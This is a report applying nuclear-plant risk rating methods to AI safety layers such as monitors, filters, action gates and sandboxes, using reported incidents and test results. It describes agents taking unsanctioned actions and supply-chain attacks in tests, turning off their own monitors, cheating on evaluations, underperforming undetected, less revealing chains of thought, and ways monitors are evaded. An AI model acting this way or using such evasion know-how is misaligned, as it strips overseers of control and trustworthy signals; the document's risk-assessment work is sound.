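The function needs careful wording because many AI layers fail only in certain circumstances. For a design flaw, the NRC has inspectors name both the function the equipment would not perform and the conditions under which it would fail. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers its Claude Mythos Preview model, describes a monitor whose performance depended on such conditions. When tested three times on each of 20 difficult transcripts, the monitor flagged 87%. With 200,000 tokens (word fragments) of harmless activity added before the harmful part,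 it flagged 63%. With another 200,000 added after it, the monitor flagged 32%, although Anthropic considers that test less like real use, where the monitor runs many times during one transcript. A fair finding would be that the monitor often misses harmful actions buried in very long transcripts, since a miss rate of about 1 in 8 applies only to the short ones.

The rater must also state which traffic the layer failed to cover. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers that stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. The gap began when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. These figures measure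 exposure, and a rater has to estimate separately how many people asked for help with a weapon.

The finding also needs a start date. The NRC's fallback is to count half the time since the equipment last worked. That method doesn't work for a layer that never covered the traffic in question, as on the feedback platforms, where the exposure is the whole period. For other AI layers, logs may supply the date if someone checks them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* recounts how a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet during cybersecurity evaluations that were supposed to be offline. One model accessed outside systems in January 2026, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. The start date is when the sandbox became misconfigured, which may be earlier than the first known incident.

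How a weakness was found helps indicate how many similar ones may still be hidden. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed its models' private reasoning to the code that scores them during training, in about 8% of episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the error, if the person checking knew to look for it. If a share p of samples is faulty, the chance of finding at least one faulty sample among n random ones is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 8% and n = 100, that chance is more than 99.9%. But an earlier error of the same kind affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, so the same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding it.

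### What each kind of degradation does to the calculation

Few failures are as clear-cut as the monitor's ten-day outage. The table applies six kinds of degradation to that example. All the numbers are invented, and the starting values are the same as before: one attempted leak on average, a 1 in 100 chance that it gets past the action gate and the permissions, and a monitor and a security team that each fail 1 time in 10.

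| Kind of degradation | What changed | Chance of a leak | Risk increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.0019 | 0 |
| Full outage | The monitor is off | 0.0100 | 0.0081 |
| Partial coverage | The monitor sees 75% of the traffic | 0.0039 | 0.0020 |
| Higher miss rate | The monitor misses 4 attempts in 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0027 |
| Slower detection | The team is too late for 5 alerts in 10 | 0.0055 | 0.0036 |
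| Alerts nobody acts on | The team never opens half of the alerts | 0.0060 | 0.0041 |
| Lost independence | The monitor misses 7 in 10 of the attempts that beat the permissions | 0.0073 | 0.0054 |

The figure for partial coverage depends on an assumption about where the harmful attempts fall. If a share q of them falls outside the monitor's view, and the monitor misses a share m of the rest, the overall miss rate is

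q + (1 − q) × m

The table sets q at 0.25, the unwatched share of the traffic. This value is right only if the agent does not favour unwatched routes. If the agent always picks them, q is 1 and the gap is as bad as a full outage.

Anthropic had to judge whether gaps in its own monitoring were more like a fixed drop in the detection rate or a weakness the model would exploit. Its monitors covered most agent activity inside the company, but a sufficiently aware AI could in principle have predicted some of the gaps, and there were simple ways to switch the monitoring off. Anthropic concluded that the gaps were probably more like a fixed drop, mainly because Mythos Preview did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess the most important ones. That is limited evidence, since the model might have kept the answer to itself, though Anthropic's tests also found it poor at keeping secrets. Redwood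 Research is more concerned about such gaps in general. It argues that safeguards are only about as strong as their weakest point, and that more capable models may learn where that is.

A safety layer can miss far more attacks when the attacker knows its weak point. A staff member of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring. The monitors caught most attacks, but about 0% of those that used the best strategy found. The average miss rate over all attacks would therefore understate the miss rate against someone who knew that strategy.

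Slower detection doesn't change the monitor's miss rate, but it leaves less time for recovery, so its effect depends on whether people can undo the harm. Anthropic calls monitoring after the fact unsuitable for unrecoverable actions. For those actions, further delay adds little risk because the monitor already provided almost no protection.

Testing the monitor alone will not show whether people act on its alerts. At Anthropic, a second stage of software discards 95% of what one of the monitors flags, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by mistake. The monitor flagged both incidents, but the second stage did not pass them on, probably because it concentrates on the most dangerous kinds of behaviour. When staff added five transcripts from a red-teaming exercise to a day's traffic, the second stage passed on four,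 but five is a very small sample. The company also regularly changes the second-stage filters without measuring how many harmful cases they then miss, so a weakness could begin there without anyone recording when.

Lost independence is the hardest kind of degradation to see, because each layer may still pass its own tests. Anthropic uses one model, Claude Opus 4.6, both to monitor its agents and to review proposed code changes automatically. Code that exploits a blind spot in that model might get past both the monitor and the reviewer. Monitors can also depend on the same evidence, and many rely on the monitored model's written reasoning.

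### When a model's reasoning reveals less

A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a task before it answers or acts. It helps a monitor because a model that plans something harmful may write the plan down. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra that the model's chain of thought was less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The accompanying system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". By the card's definition, quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*, this means the model's reasoning contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

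A finding would describe a higher miss rate in every monitor that relies on Astra's reasoning, starting from the model's first use, because nothing was switched off. OpenAI's tests suggest where the misses would occur. When testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

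OpenAI released the model and promised to keep investigating. It argued that the concern was limited because the evasion appeared largely when testers asked for it, and because Astra seemed better behaved overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

In event-tree terms, the argument is that a lower rate of initiating events offsets a higher miss rate. With the invented numbers above, halving the attempts would make up for a weaker monitor as long as it missed no more than about 31 in 100, up from 10. But if the system that raised the flags also read the chain of thought, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less. A rater should treat the finding as being about the monitor and count any better behaviour separately, in the estimate of how often the monitor is needed.

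Anthropic's training error may have weakened the same evidence. If the reward code has access to a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave out whatever lowers its score. The error exposed reasoning in episodes involving computer use, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering exercises. It also affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning. It judged that this and other errors in the model's development posed no significant safety risk given the model's capabilities, but that the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

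Its evidence included tests of whether the model could carry out a secret side task undetected. In one test, the success rate on transcripts with long reasoning rose from about 0% for previous models to about 3.8%. The rate is low, which supports the company's conclusion about the present risk. The test can't show how much the error contributed to the increase, because the models differ in many other ways and Opus 4.6 had the same error.

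OpenAI made a similar mistake and found it by scanning past training runs with an automatic detector. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's conclusion that the effects were unlikely to be substantial. OpenAI reached this conclusion mainly because letting graders see the reasoning made no easily measured difference to their scores, and because a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. For one model, GPT-5.4 Instant, the company also repeated the training and found the measure unaffected, which is a more direct test than comparing a model with its predecessor.

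Redwood Research mostly agreed, and estimated that the evidence removed 80% of its initial concern. The remaining concern is about rare behaviour that an average would not pick up. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the training runs of GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of those, and the grader marked it down each time, 15 runs in a million would be affected (the review gives 150, a multiplication error). The average would hardly change, but in a very large training programme even so few runs might teach the model to stop mentioning such goals. Redwood Research tentatively judges the chance of this kind of suppression to be 3%.

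Redwood Research thinks that even then, the model's reasoning would probably reveal an attempt to do damage. The company would mainly have lost evidence about the model's goals. The importance of that loss depends on which harm the rating is about.

### Choosing the end state

Reactor analysts can rate most equipment against core damage because the worst accidents involve damage to the core. Core damage is a definite event on the way to a disaster, though it need not hurt anyone outside the plant. Anthropic's own assessment similarly tracks six intermediate events, such as a model copying itself to an outside server. Anthropic expects the overwhelming majority of the risk it is assessing to arise through these events or similar ones.

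An end state has to be an event that either happens or does not. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, and gives two for advanced AI: capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims. Both are good headings for a safety case, but they are properties of a model, so nobody could calculate the chance of one occurring during a ten-day outage. For a rating, they have to be restated as events, such as "the model gives someone serious help with making a weapon" or "an agent takes an irreversible, unauthorised action on an outside system". Different layers guard against these two events.

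| Layer | Irreversible action on an outside system | Serious help to a weapons maker |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | No credit if the agent itself starts the action | Counts |
| Real-time filters | Count only if they also check the agent's actions | Count |
| Access controls | Limit what the agent can reach | Limit who can ask |
| Action gate and sandbox | Count | Little use if the help is text |
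| Monitor that reads logs later | Too late for the first action | Too late for the first answer, but may interrupt a long project |
| Human approval | Counts if it comes before the action | Rare in a chat product |

Anthropic's listed safeguards against chemical and biological weapons include real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. The bounty helps the company find weak layers but cannot stop an attempt in progress, so it should not count as a layer.

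The gap on the feedback platforms could well deserve a high rating against the weapons end state, because the classifiers are a main defence there. The Next Web also mentions vetting by outside vendors, which might count as an access control. The same gap adds almost no risk of the other end state. The misconfigured sandbox is the reverse case, because it opened a route to other people's systems but did little to help anyone make a weapon.

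In its own assessment, Anthropic rated monitoring differently against two kinds of harm, using judgement supported by tests. It rated monitoring a moderate safeguard against targeted sabotage of its safety research, because people could reverse most of the harm if they caught it quickly, and catching even a few attempts would prompt a search for the rest. It rated monitoring weak against a model that does slightly worse work on safety projects, because the model might never mention what it was doing.

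The end state's place in the chain of events also matters. If the end state were "someone builds a weapon", the rater would have to estimate how much protection laboratory suppliers, the police and the difficulty of the work provide, and an AI company can't measure any of these well. If it is "the model gives serious help", the evidence is in the company's own logs, though experts have to define serious help in advance. The company should choose its end states before it calculates anything, because once it has seen the results it could easily pick the one that makes the finding look minor.

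### Assuming the layer was absent

Measuring how much a layer weakened can take weeks. A rater can first assume that the layer was absent, as in the nuclear screening phase, and stop if even that adds little risk. The NRC lets inspectors make this assumption even for a train that still works but is less reliable because it has lost one of two interchangeable pumps.

In the table above, a monitor that misses 4 attempts in 10 adds a risk of 0.0027, while a missing monitor adds 0.0081. If the company takes special action only above 0.01, the rater can stop without measuring the miss rate. If the threshold is 0.005, the finding fails the screen and someone has to measure the miss rate, which here would bring the added risk back below the threshold.

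The result is a maximum only if everything else in the calculation stays the same. If the configuration change that turned off the monitor had also disabled the permissions, the chance of a leak would be 0.1, ten times the figure for a missing monitor alone. Before trusting the screen, a rater should check that the other layers were working and did not depend on the one that failed.

The rate of initiating events may also change. Wisakanto and colleagues note that an AI system, unlike a pump, can discover and exploit failures that nobody knew about, so its failure rate can change over time. An agent that notices the monitor is off might make more attempts. A faulty layer can also be worse than a missing one because of how people react. Engineers who know the monitor is off may read the logs themselves or stop the agent, whereas those with a monitor that misses some problems may take a lack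 of alerts as a sign that nothing is wrong and skip other checks.

Screening can also exaggerate a failure's significance. When equipment fails only under a particular condition, the NRC requires an analyst to estimate how likely that condition is and does not let inspectors rate the equipment as simply unavailable. For the monitor that struggles with long transcripts, an analyst would still need to estimate the share of harmful attempts that occur in transcripts that long.

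When a model's chain of thought becomes less revealing, assuming that the entire monitor is absent would greatly overstate the loss, because monitors also read the model's actions. In one of Anthropic's tests, a monitor flagged 97% of secret side tasks when the model reasoned at length first and 94% when it did not, so the miss rate doubled from 3% to 6%. The comparison is imperfect because a model that cannot reason at length may also be worse at hiding, and the figures do not come from Astra. They still suggest that a better first assumption is a working monitor without access to the reasoning.

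Screening weaknesses one at a time can also miss a serious combination of them. This is partly why the NRC encourages inspectors to take a finding to the second phase even when it screens as Green.

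## How often the layer is called upon

A missing layer adds risk only if a situation arises that calls for it. The assumed rate for the ten-day monitor outage was one attempted leak per 100,000 actions. If the true rate were one in 10,000, every risk in that calculation would be about ten times higher. This rate is often the least certain number in an AI rating, partly because incidents can start in very different ways.

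### Four sources of initiating events

People may deliberately misuse the system. An agent may read a web page or file in which an outsider has planted instructions. An agent may also start an unauthorised action without outside prompting. A member of staff may make a configuration mistake, such as telling an agent to save confidential work in a public folder.

Exposure to each of these depends on how much people use the system, so the number of days is a poor measure of it. Nuclear inspectors can reasonably count days because a running reactor can lose grid power at any hour.

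| Source | Count exposure in | One event is | Where a rate can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Conversations or users | One person's attempt, however many messages it takes | Filter logs, corrected for what the filter misses |
| Planted instructions | Outside documents the agent reads | The agent reading one such document | Checks on a sample of what agents read |
| The agent's own unauthorised actions | Actions or sessions | One session in which it starts such an action | Logs of the action gate and sandbox, or tests |
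| Configuration mistakes | Changes to the configuration | One harmful change | Change history and audits |

The rate at which the layer is called upon and the rate at which it misses must use the same unit. Suppose a filter misses 1 in 100 harmful messages, and an attacker rephrases a request 200 times. If each try independently has a 1% chance of getting through, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. A rater who counts attackers but uses the miss rate for messages would understate the risk by a factor of almost 90.

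Misuse rates also differ between groups of users. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it considers higher risk, and a rater can use the same kind of split. Suppose 1% of a million conversations come from such accounts and 1 in 1,000 of these is a serious attempt at misuse, compared with 1 in a million elsewhere. The small group then accounts for 10 expected attempts and everyone else for about one. An outage that affected only ordinary accounts would matter far less than its share of the traffic suggests. (These rates are invented.)

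Planted instructions can arrive in clusters, because agents in hundreds of sessions may read the same popular page. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to such instructions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Greater robustness lowers the share of planted instructions that succeed, but not how often an agent encounters them. Other agents may also plant instructions. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, one agent tried to plant them where it reasoned that other AI systems might follow them, according to the institute's *Incident Report*.

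A configuration mistake is an initiating event only if it starts the harm itself, so one that just turns off a layer should be described as part of the degraded condition. In Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, the open internet connection was a missing layer, and the agents' actions on outside systems were the initiating events.

The same case shows why configuration mistakes should not be counted per session. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 evaluation sessions, or about 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later found a fourth in sessions it had left out. Anthropic notes that all four happened in evaluations built by one partner. The rate per session therefore depends heavily on how many sessions used that partner's set-up, and a company cannot use it to estimate how likely its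 next configuration change is to go wrong.

### From a rate to expected demands

If λ is the number of initiating events per unit of exposure and E is the exposure, the expected number of demands on the layer is

N = λ × E

The company with the dead monitor could estimate λ from its action gate. Suppose the gate blocked 9 attempts to send code outside during the last million actions. If it catches 9 in 10, there were probably about 10 attempts, or 1 in 100,000 actions. Unlike the count of blocked attempts, the catch rate may be assumed rather than measured, and the estimate leaves out any kind of attempt the gate cannot recognise.

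The expected number of attempts, N, is 1 for the 100,000 actions taken during the ten-day outage. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−N), or 63%.

Now suppose the company was preparing a product launch, and for two of the ten days the agent took 60,000 actions a day instead of 10,000. The exposure is 8 × 10,000 + 2 × 60,000 = 200,000 actions, and N is 2. The risk increase doubles from 0.0081 to 0.0162, although the outage still lasted ten days. A rater should also check what the extra actions were. If they came from one routine job repeated thousands of times, the rate per action for that job might be much lower, and the job would need its own λ.

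Expected demands from different sources can be added only if they meet the same layers. The earlier calculation covered only the agent's own attempts. The table below adds the other sources, again with invented numbers. In this example, a staff mistake sends the code to a public folder that both the gate and the permissions treat as approved, so only the monitor and the security team can stop the leak.

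| Source | Exposure over ten days | Rate | Expected events | Share that passes the gate and permissions | Risk increase with the monitor off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | 3,000 conversations | 1 in 100,000 | 0.03 | 1 in 100 | 0.0002 |
| Planted instructions | 20,000 documents | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 1 in 100 | 0.0016 |
| The agent's own actions | 100,000 actions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 100 | 0.0081 |
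| Configuration mistakes | 50 changes | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 | All | 0.0405 |

The total is about 0.05, or 1 in 20. Configuration mistakes contribute 80% of it even though they are 20 times rarer than the agent's own attempts, so a rater who looked only at the most frequent source would miss most of the risk.

### Rates from tests of agents

The UK institute, AISI, has measured how often agents start unauthorised actions. In the July exercise described earlier, they did so in 10 of 122 runs (8.2%). The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking, were off.

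The rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions AISI counted, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. The overall rate would probably have been higher if AISI had run Mythos 5 more often.

The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Ten affected runs therefore provide less evidence about the rate than ten independent ones would.

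AISI then built a simulation of the most serious behaviour. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, ran 100 scenarios five times each. An agent faced a hard hacking exercise in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They counted attempts to deliver malicious code to an open-source project outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated every response, so no real system was at risk.

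GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer scenarios. These figures are lower bounds within the simulation, because some runs reached their time limit while the agent was still on an earlier step. In a later study, also at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran eight recent models through 100 simulated scenarios and found that at least one model besides Mythos 5 attacked outside targets (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026).

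AISI has also measured cheating, a broader kind of event. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines it as taking a shortcut that is outside a task's scope or against its rules, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking the wrong system. Each of the five models cheated in some of its 475 runs. The Decoder reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 runs. An AI monitor counted the cases and may have missed some, so AISI treats these figures too as lower bounds.

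OpenAI ran its own test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 48% for Sol and 0% for Astra. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* adds that the tasks were difficult or impossible and that the figure for Sol is without its production safeguards. There are therefore at least four published rates for Sol:

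| Test | What counted as an event | Conditions | Rate for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live exercise | Unsanctioned action against real people or organisations | 35 runs, internet on, classifiers off | 2.9% |
| AISI, simulated attacks | Delivery of malicious code outside the exercise | 100 scenarios, five runs each, classifiers off | 6.3% |
| AISI, cheating | Any forbidden or out-of-scope shortcut | 475 runs of hacking tasks | 12.6% |
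| OpenAI, scope test | Going beyond the authorised target | Difficult or impossible tasks, no production safeguards | 48.2% |

The highest rate is 17 times the lowest, and none of the rates shows how often Sol misbehaves in general. The models' ranking also depends on the test, since Astra did far worse than Sol in AISI's simulation and far better in OpenAI's test. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a clarification of how its scope test relates to the model's training. It also cautioned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A rater should therefore not enter zero for Astra based on one test.

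### Why test rates don't carry over to ordinary use

Suppose the company with the failed monitor used AISI's 29.2% for its coding agent. AISI's simulated runs lasted at most 200 turns. If every run had lasted all 200 and each turn had the same chance of an attack, the rate would be about 1 attack in 580 turns. Counting each turn as one action, we would expect the agent to have started about 170 attacks during the outage, and a gate that stops 9 in 10 would have blocked more than 150. Any company that read its gate's log would know that this estimate was wrong.

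The borrowed rate is useless as an estimate for ordinary work, mainly because Souly and colleagues wanted to find out whether the behaviour occurs and sensibly chose scenarios likely to produce it. They told the model that wrote the scenarios which situations were likely to lead to the behaviour. Their average covers 100 scenarios, including the ten that had most often led Astra out of bounds in early testing.

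Task difficulty also matters, because AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. In some July runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. A coding agent that fixes routine bugs rarely gets that stuck. Converting to a rate per turn is also less reliable, since an agent may behave well for hours and then break a rule once every permitted route has failed.

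Instructions can change the rate as much as the choice of model does. In the ten scenarios where Astra attacked most often, Souly and colleagues added a line stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. The number of runs with attacks fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. In the July exercise, AISI had not explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and OpenAI mentions this as a possible contributing cause.

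In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs and always received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs. An agent at work may be able to ask an engineer, whose "no" might have prevented some of those attacks. However, a company that runs agents overnight with automatic replies is closer to the test conditions.

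A model's suspicion that it is being tested can raise or lower the rate of attacks. Souly and colleagues believe Astra may have carried out some of its attacks because it recognised that it was in a simulation, where an attack harms nobody. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models generally refrain from attacking when they suspect an alignment test, which checks whether they behave as their developers intend. The same researchers advise evaluators to treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

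Questioning a model cannot replace observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues let Mythos 5 continue a simulated version of the July attack after adding evidence that the target was a real person. With enough evidence, the model usually said, when questioned separately, that the attack would harm someone and was out of scope, but it still continued attacking in every observed run. Only an explicit instruction not to attack stopped most of the runs, and 3 of 25 still went ahead.

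Evidence from work that resembles ordinary use is more reassuring but less exact. OpenAI tested Astra in realistic browsing and office settings and found it significantly less likely than Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions. In July, AISI saw no clear sign of similar attacks outside testing, but said it could not yet tell how likely they were in other contexts. Help Net Security mentions an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal. A single incident like this shows that such break-ins can happen, but estimating their rate would also require the number of comparable sessions without one.

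Test rates are most useful when the layer was degraded under conditions similar to those of the test. If the monitor had failed while the company was running hacking tests, with classifiers off and very hard tasks, AISI's figures would be a reasonable starting point. For routine coding, the company's gate log is better evidence, even if the count is small.

Even a well-measured rate can go out of date. AISI allowed internet access in its tests because it judged the risk acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network that Sol failed to take over in every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median cost of a success was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The models' safeguards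 were off and no security team was defending the network, so the results do not predict successful attacks. But if attempts become cheaper, people will probably make more of them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating, and it attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them. A rater therefore can't simply scale an old rate up with capability. The company should measure the rate again whenever it changes the model or gives the agent substantially different work.

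### When the event waits for the layer to fail

The main objection to this arithmetic is that λ may depend on whether the layer is working. An attacker who learns that a filter is off may choose that day to try, and an agent may behave differently when it judges that nobody is watching. In a nuclear plant, by contrast, a broken emergency pump does not make the power grid less reliable. Wisakanto and colleagues make the related argument that standard calculations of the time between failures are insufficient for AI, because retraining or a new release can change how a system makes decisions. They compare the task to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

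The objection is right that a single fixed rate can be badly wrong. Part of the problem can be solved by using conditional rates, one for when the attacker or agent does not know that the layer is down and one for when it does:

N = λ(unaware) × E(unaware) + λ(aware) × E(aware)

Suppose a chatbot's weapons filter is off for ten days of steady traffic, and normally one serious attempt occurs in that time. Nobody outside the company knows for the first nine days. On the tenth, someone posts about the gap online, and attempts become 50 times as frequent. The expected number of attempts is 0.9 + 5 = 5.9, so the last day contributes more than five times as much as the other nine together. The finding should therefore record when outsiders could first have known about the gap.

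For an agent, the rater has to identify the sessions in which it could have noticed that the layer was down. Suppose 20,000 of the coding agent's 100,000 actions came in sessions where it had opened the configuration file that showed the monitor was off, and it attempted leaks ten times as often in those sessions. N would be 0.8 + 2 = 2.8, and the risk increase would be 0.026, about three times the earlier figure. If the agent turned off the monitor itself, as OpenAI's agents did, the rater should assume it knew the monitor was off for every later action in that session.

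The tenfold factor in this example is an assumption. A company could measure the actual factor by giving an agent the same tasks with and without signs that a monitor is running, and comparing how often it oversteps. The comparison works only if the agent believes the signs, and a capable model may suspect that the apparently unwatched condition is itself a test. AISI's findings about suspected tests show that a model's beliefs about its situation can affect what it does, but they concern tests rather than monitors, so they can't be used to estimate the factor.

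Where no measurement exists, a rater can move the event up one frequency row, a factor of about ten, as nuclear inspectors do. The rater can also work backwards from the decision. If k is the factor by which the agent's rate rose during the whole outage, the risk increase in the ten-day example is about 0.01 × k − 0.0019. If the company takes special action above 0.05, the rating changes once k exceeds about 5. The team then only has to decide whether a fivefold rise is plausible, which is easier than estimating k.

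The layers that kept working may help show whether attempts became more frequent during the outage. The gate should have blocked about one attempt in that time at the normal rate, about nine at ten times that rate, and about 90 at 100 times. If its log shows only one block, a large rise is unlikely. This holds only if the attempts took a route the gate checks, because the log would not record attempts by an agent that knew how to avoid the gate.

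A worst-case bound avoids estimating the rate altogether. The rater counts the occasions on which an aware attacker or agent could have acted, and assumes that it tried every time. If there were n such occasions and each attempt had at most a chance r of getting past the remaining layers, then

P(harm) ≤ n × r

This holds even if the attempts were connected. Suppose the coding agent could have known about the outage in 10 sessions and made one attempt in each. With r at 1 in 100, the chance of a leak from those sessions is at most 10%. If stronger layers had reduced r to 1 in 10,000, the chance would be at most 0.1%, and the team might reasonably stop there.

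The bound stops being useful when n is large. If the agent could have known in all of 2,000 sessions, n × r is 20, which sets no limit on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. This will nearly always happen with a public chatbot that has millions of users. If the company used such bounds as its ratings, most long outages would get the top grade, and the company could no longer tell which to deal with first. It would do better to report a range from the normal rate to the highest rate its logs allow.

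The value of r may depend on awareness too. Someone who can choose when to act can often also choose how, and will look for the route where the remaining layers are weakest. A value of r measured on average attacks would have been far too low for the best strategy that METR's tester found for evading Anthropic's monitors. The bound is then only as good as the layers that still work against an opponent who knows about them, such as withholding a permission that the agent cannot otherwise obtain.

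## How much credit the remaining layers deserve

Every risk figure for the ten-day outage depends on the share of attempts that get past the layers still working. In the example, that share was 1 in 100 because the action gate and the permissions each missed 1 attempt in 10 and failed independently. If they always missed the same attempts, the share would be 1 in 10, and a rating based on 1 in 100 would be ten times too low. A rater therefore has to decide which layers to count and whether their failures are independent enough to multiply their miss rates.

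### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers in the process industries, such as oil and chemicals, often make this decision with layer of protection analysis. Jahanian (2025), in *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions*, gives the basic formula, in which each p is the probability that one layer fails when needed:

frequency of the hazardous event = frequency of the initiating event × p₁ × p₂ × …

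Suppose the level controller on a chemical tank fails once in 10 years, and the tank begins to overfill. The operator fails to respond to the high-level alarm 1 time in 10, and an automatic shut-off valve fails 1 time in 100. The tank then overflows about once in 10,000 years. If the company tolerates only one overflow in 100,000 years, it needs a further layer that fails no more than 1 time in 10. (These numbers are invented.)

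The multiplication is valid only if the layers are independent of each other and of the initiating event. Jahanian notes that this condition is not always easy to satisfy. The tank's alarm, for example, may use the same level sensor as the controller. If that sensor sticks, it causes the overfilling and keeps the alarm from sounding. The alarm then deserves no credit against that event, however well it works at other times.

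An AI layer can fail the same test. If an agent begins an unauthorised action by switching off its monitor, as in one of OpenAI's October disclosures, the monitor deserves no credit for the rest of that session. The failure is less obvious with planted instructions, where the text that hijacks an agent can also include a message meant to fool the model that checks the agent's actions.

Jahanian also separates layers that prevent the hazardous event from layers that only limit the damage afterwards. If the end state is code leaving the company, a response team that persuades an outside host to delete the code limits the damage, but it gets no credit against that end state because the code has already left. The nuclear rules also require that a credited layer be able to do the whole job alone and that its owner keep checking that it works.

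When layers depend on each other, Jahanian recommends fault tree analysis, which starts from the unwanted event and works back through the combinations of faults that could produce it. This takes specialised tools and skill. An event tree can also account for dependence, but only if each branch uses the layer's miss rate for attempts that the earlier layers missed. Raters rarely have that figure and may be tempted to use the layer's overall miss rate instead.

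### Common-cause failure and the beta factor

In a common-cause failure, several layers fail together for one shared reason. Engineers often describe how much this matters with the beta factor, β. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, defines it as the conditional probability that a common cause takes out the other layers too. If two layers each fail with probability p, and a share β of each layer's failures comes from a cause that defeats both, the probability that both fail is roughly

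βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Suppose the gate and the permissions in the outage example both use the same list of approved addresses, and 1 attempt in 50 goes to an address that someone added by mistake. Each layer still misses 1 attempt in 10 overall, so a fifth of its misses come from the list and β is 0.2. Together the layers miss 0.02 + 0.08² = 0.0264 of attempts, or about 1 in 38. Their joint credit falls from 2 points to 1.6, and the chance of a leak during the outage rises from 1% to 2.6%.

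Shared causes of failure matter more when the layers are more reliable. Two layers that each fail 1 time in 1,000 would fail together once in a million times if they were independent, but about once in 10,000 with a β of 0.1. The second layer can add at most −log₁₀ β points, however reliable the layers are. That is one point at a β of 0.1 and 0.3 points at a β of 0.5. The NRC gives three points to a group of similar trains, where two independent trains would get four, and this matches a β of about 0.1.

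### Yang's test of gates on agent actions

Finding β for an AI system requires running several layers on the same cases and counting how often they miss together. Yang did this for gates that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. Of the 1,119 labelled actions in the test set, 560 were harmful enough to block, 379 were acceptable, and 180 deserved only a warning. The calculation of misses excluded those 180.

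One gate was a rule layer, a set of 174 patterns that software compared with the text of each action. The other four were judges, general-purpose language models that read each action and returned a verdict: GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because many descriptions revealed the answer. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

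Opus and Haiku each missed 59 of the 560 harmful actions. The last column shows each measured miss rate converted into layer credit.

| Layers | Harmful actions missed | Prediction if independent | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 75 (13.4%) | | 0.9 |
| One judge (Opus) | 59 (10.5%) | | 1.0 |
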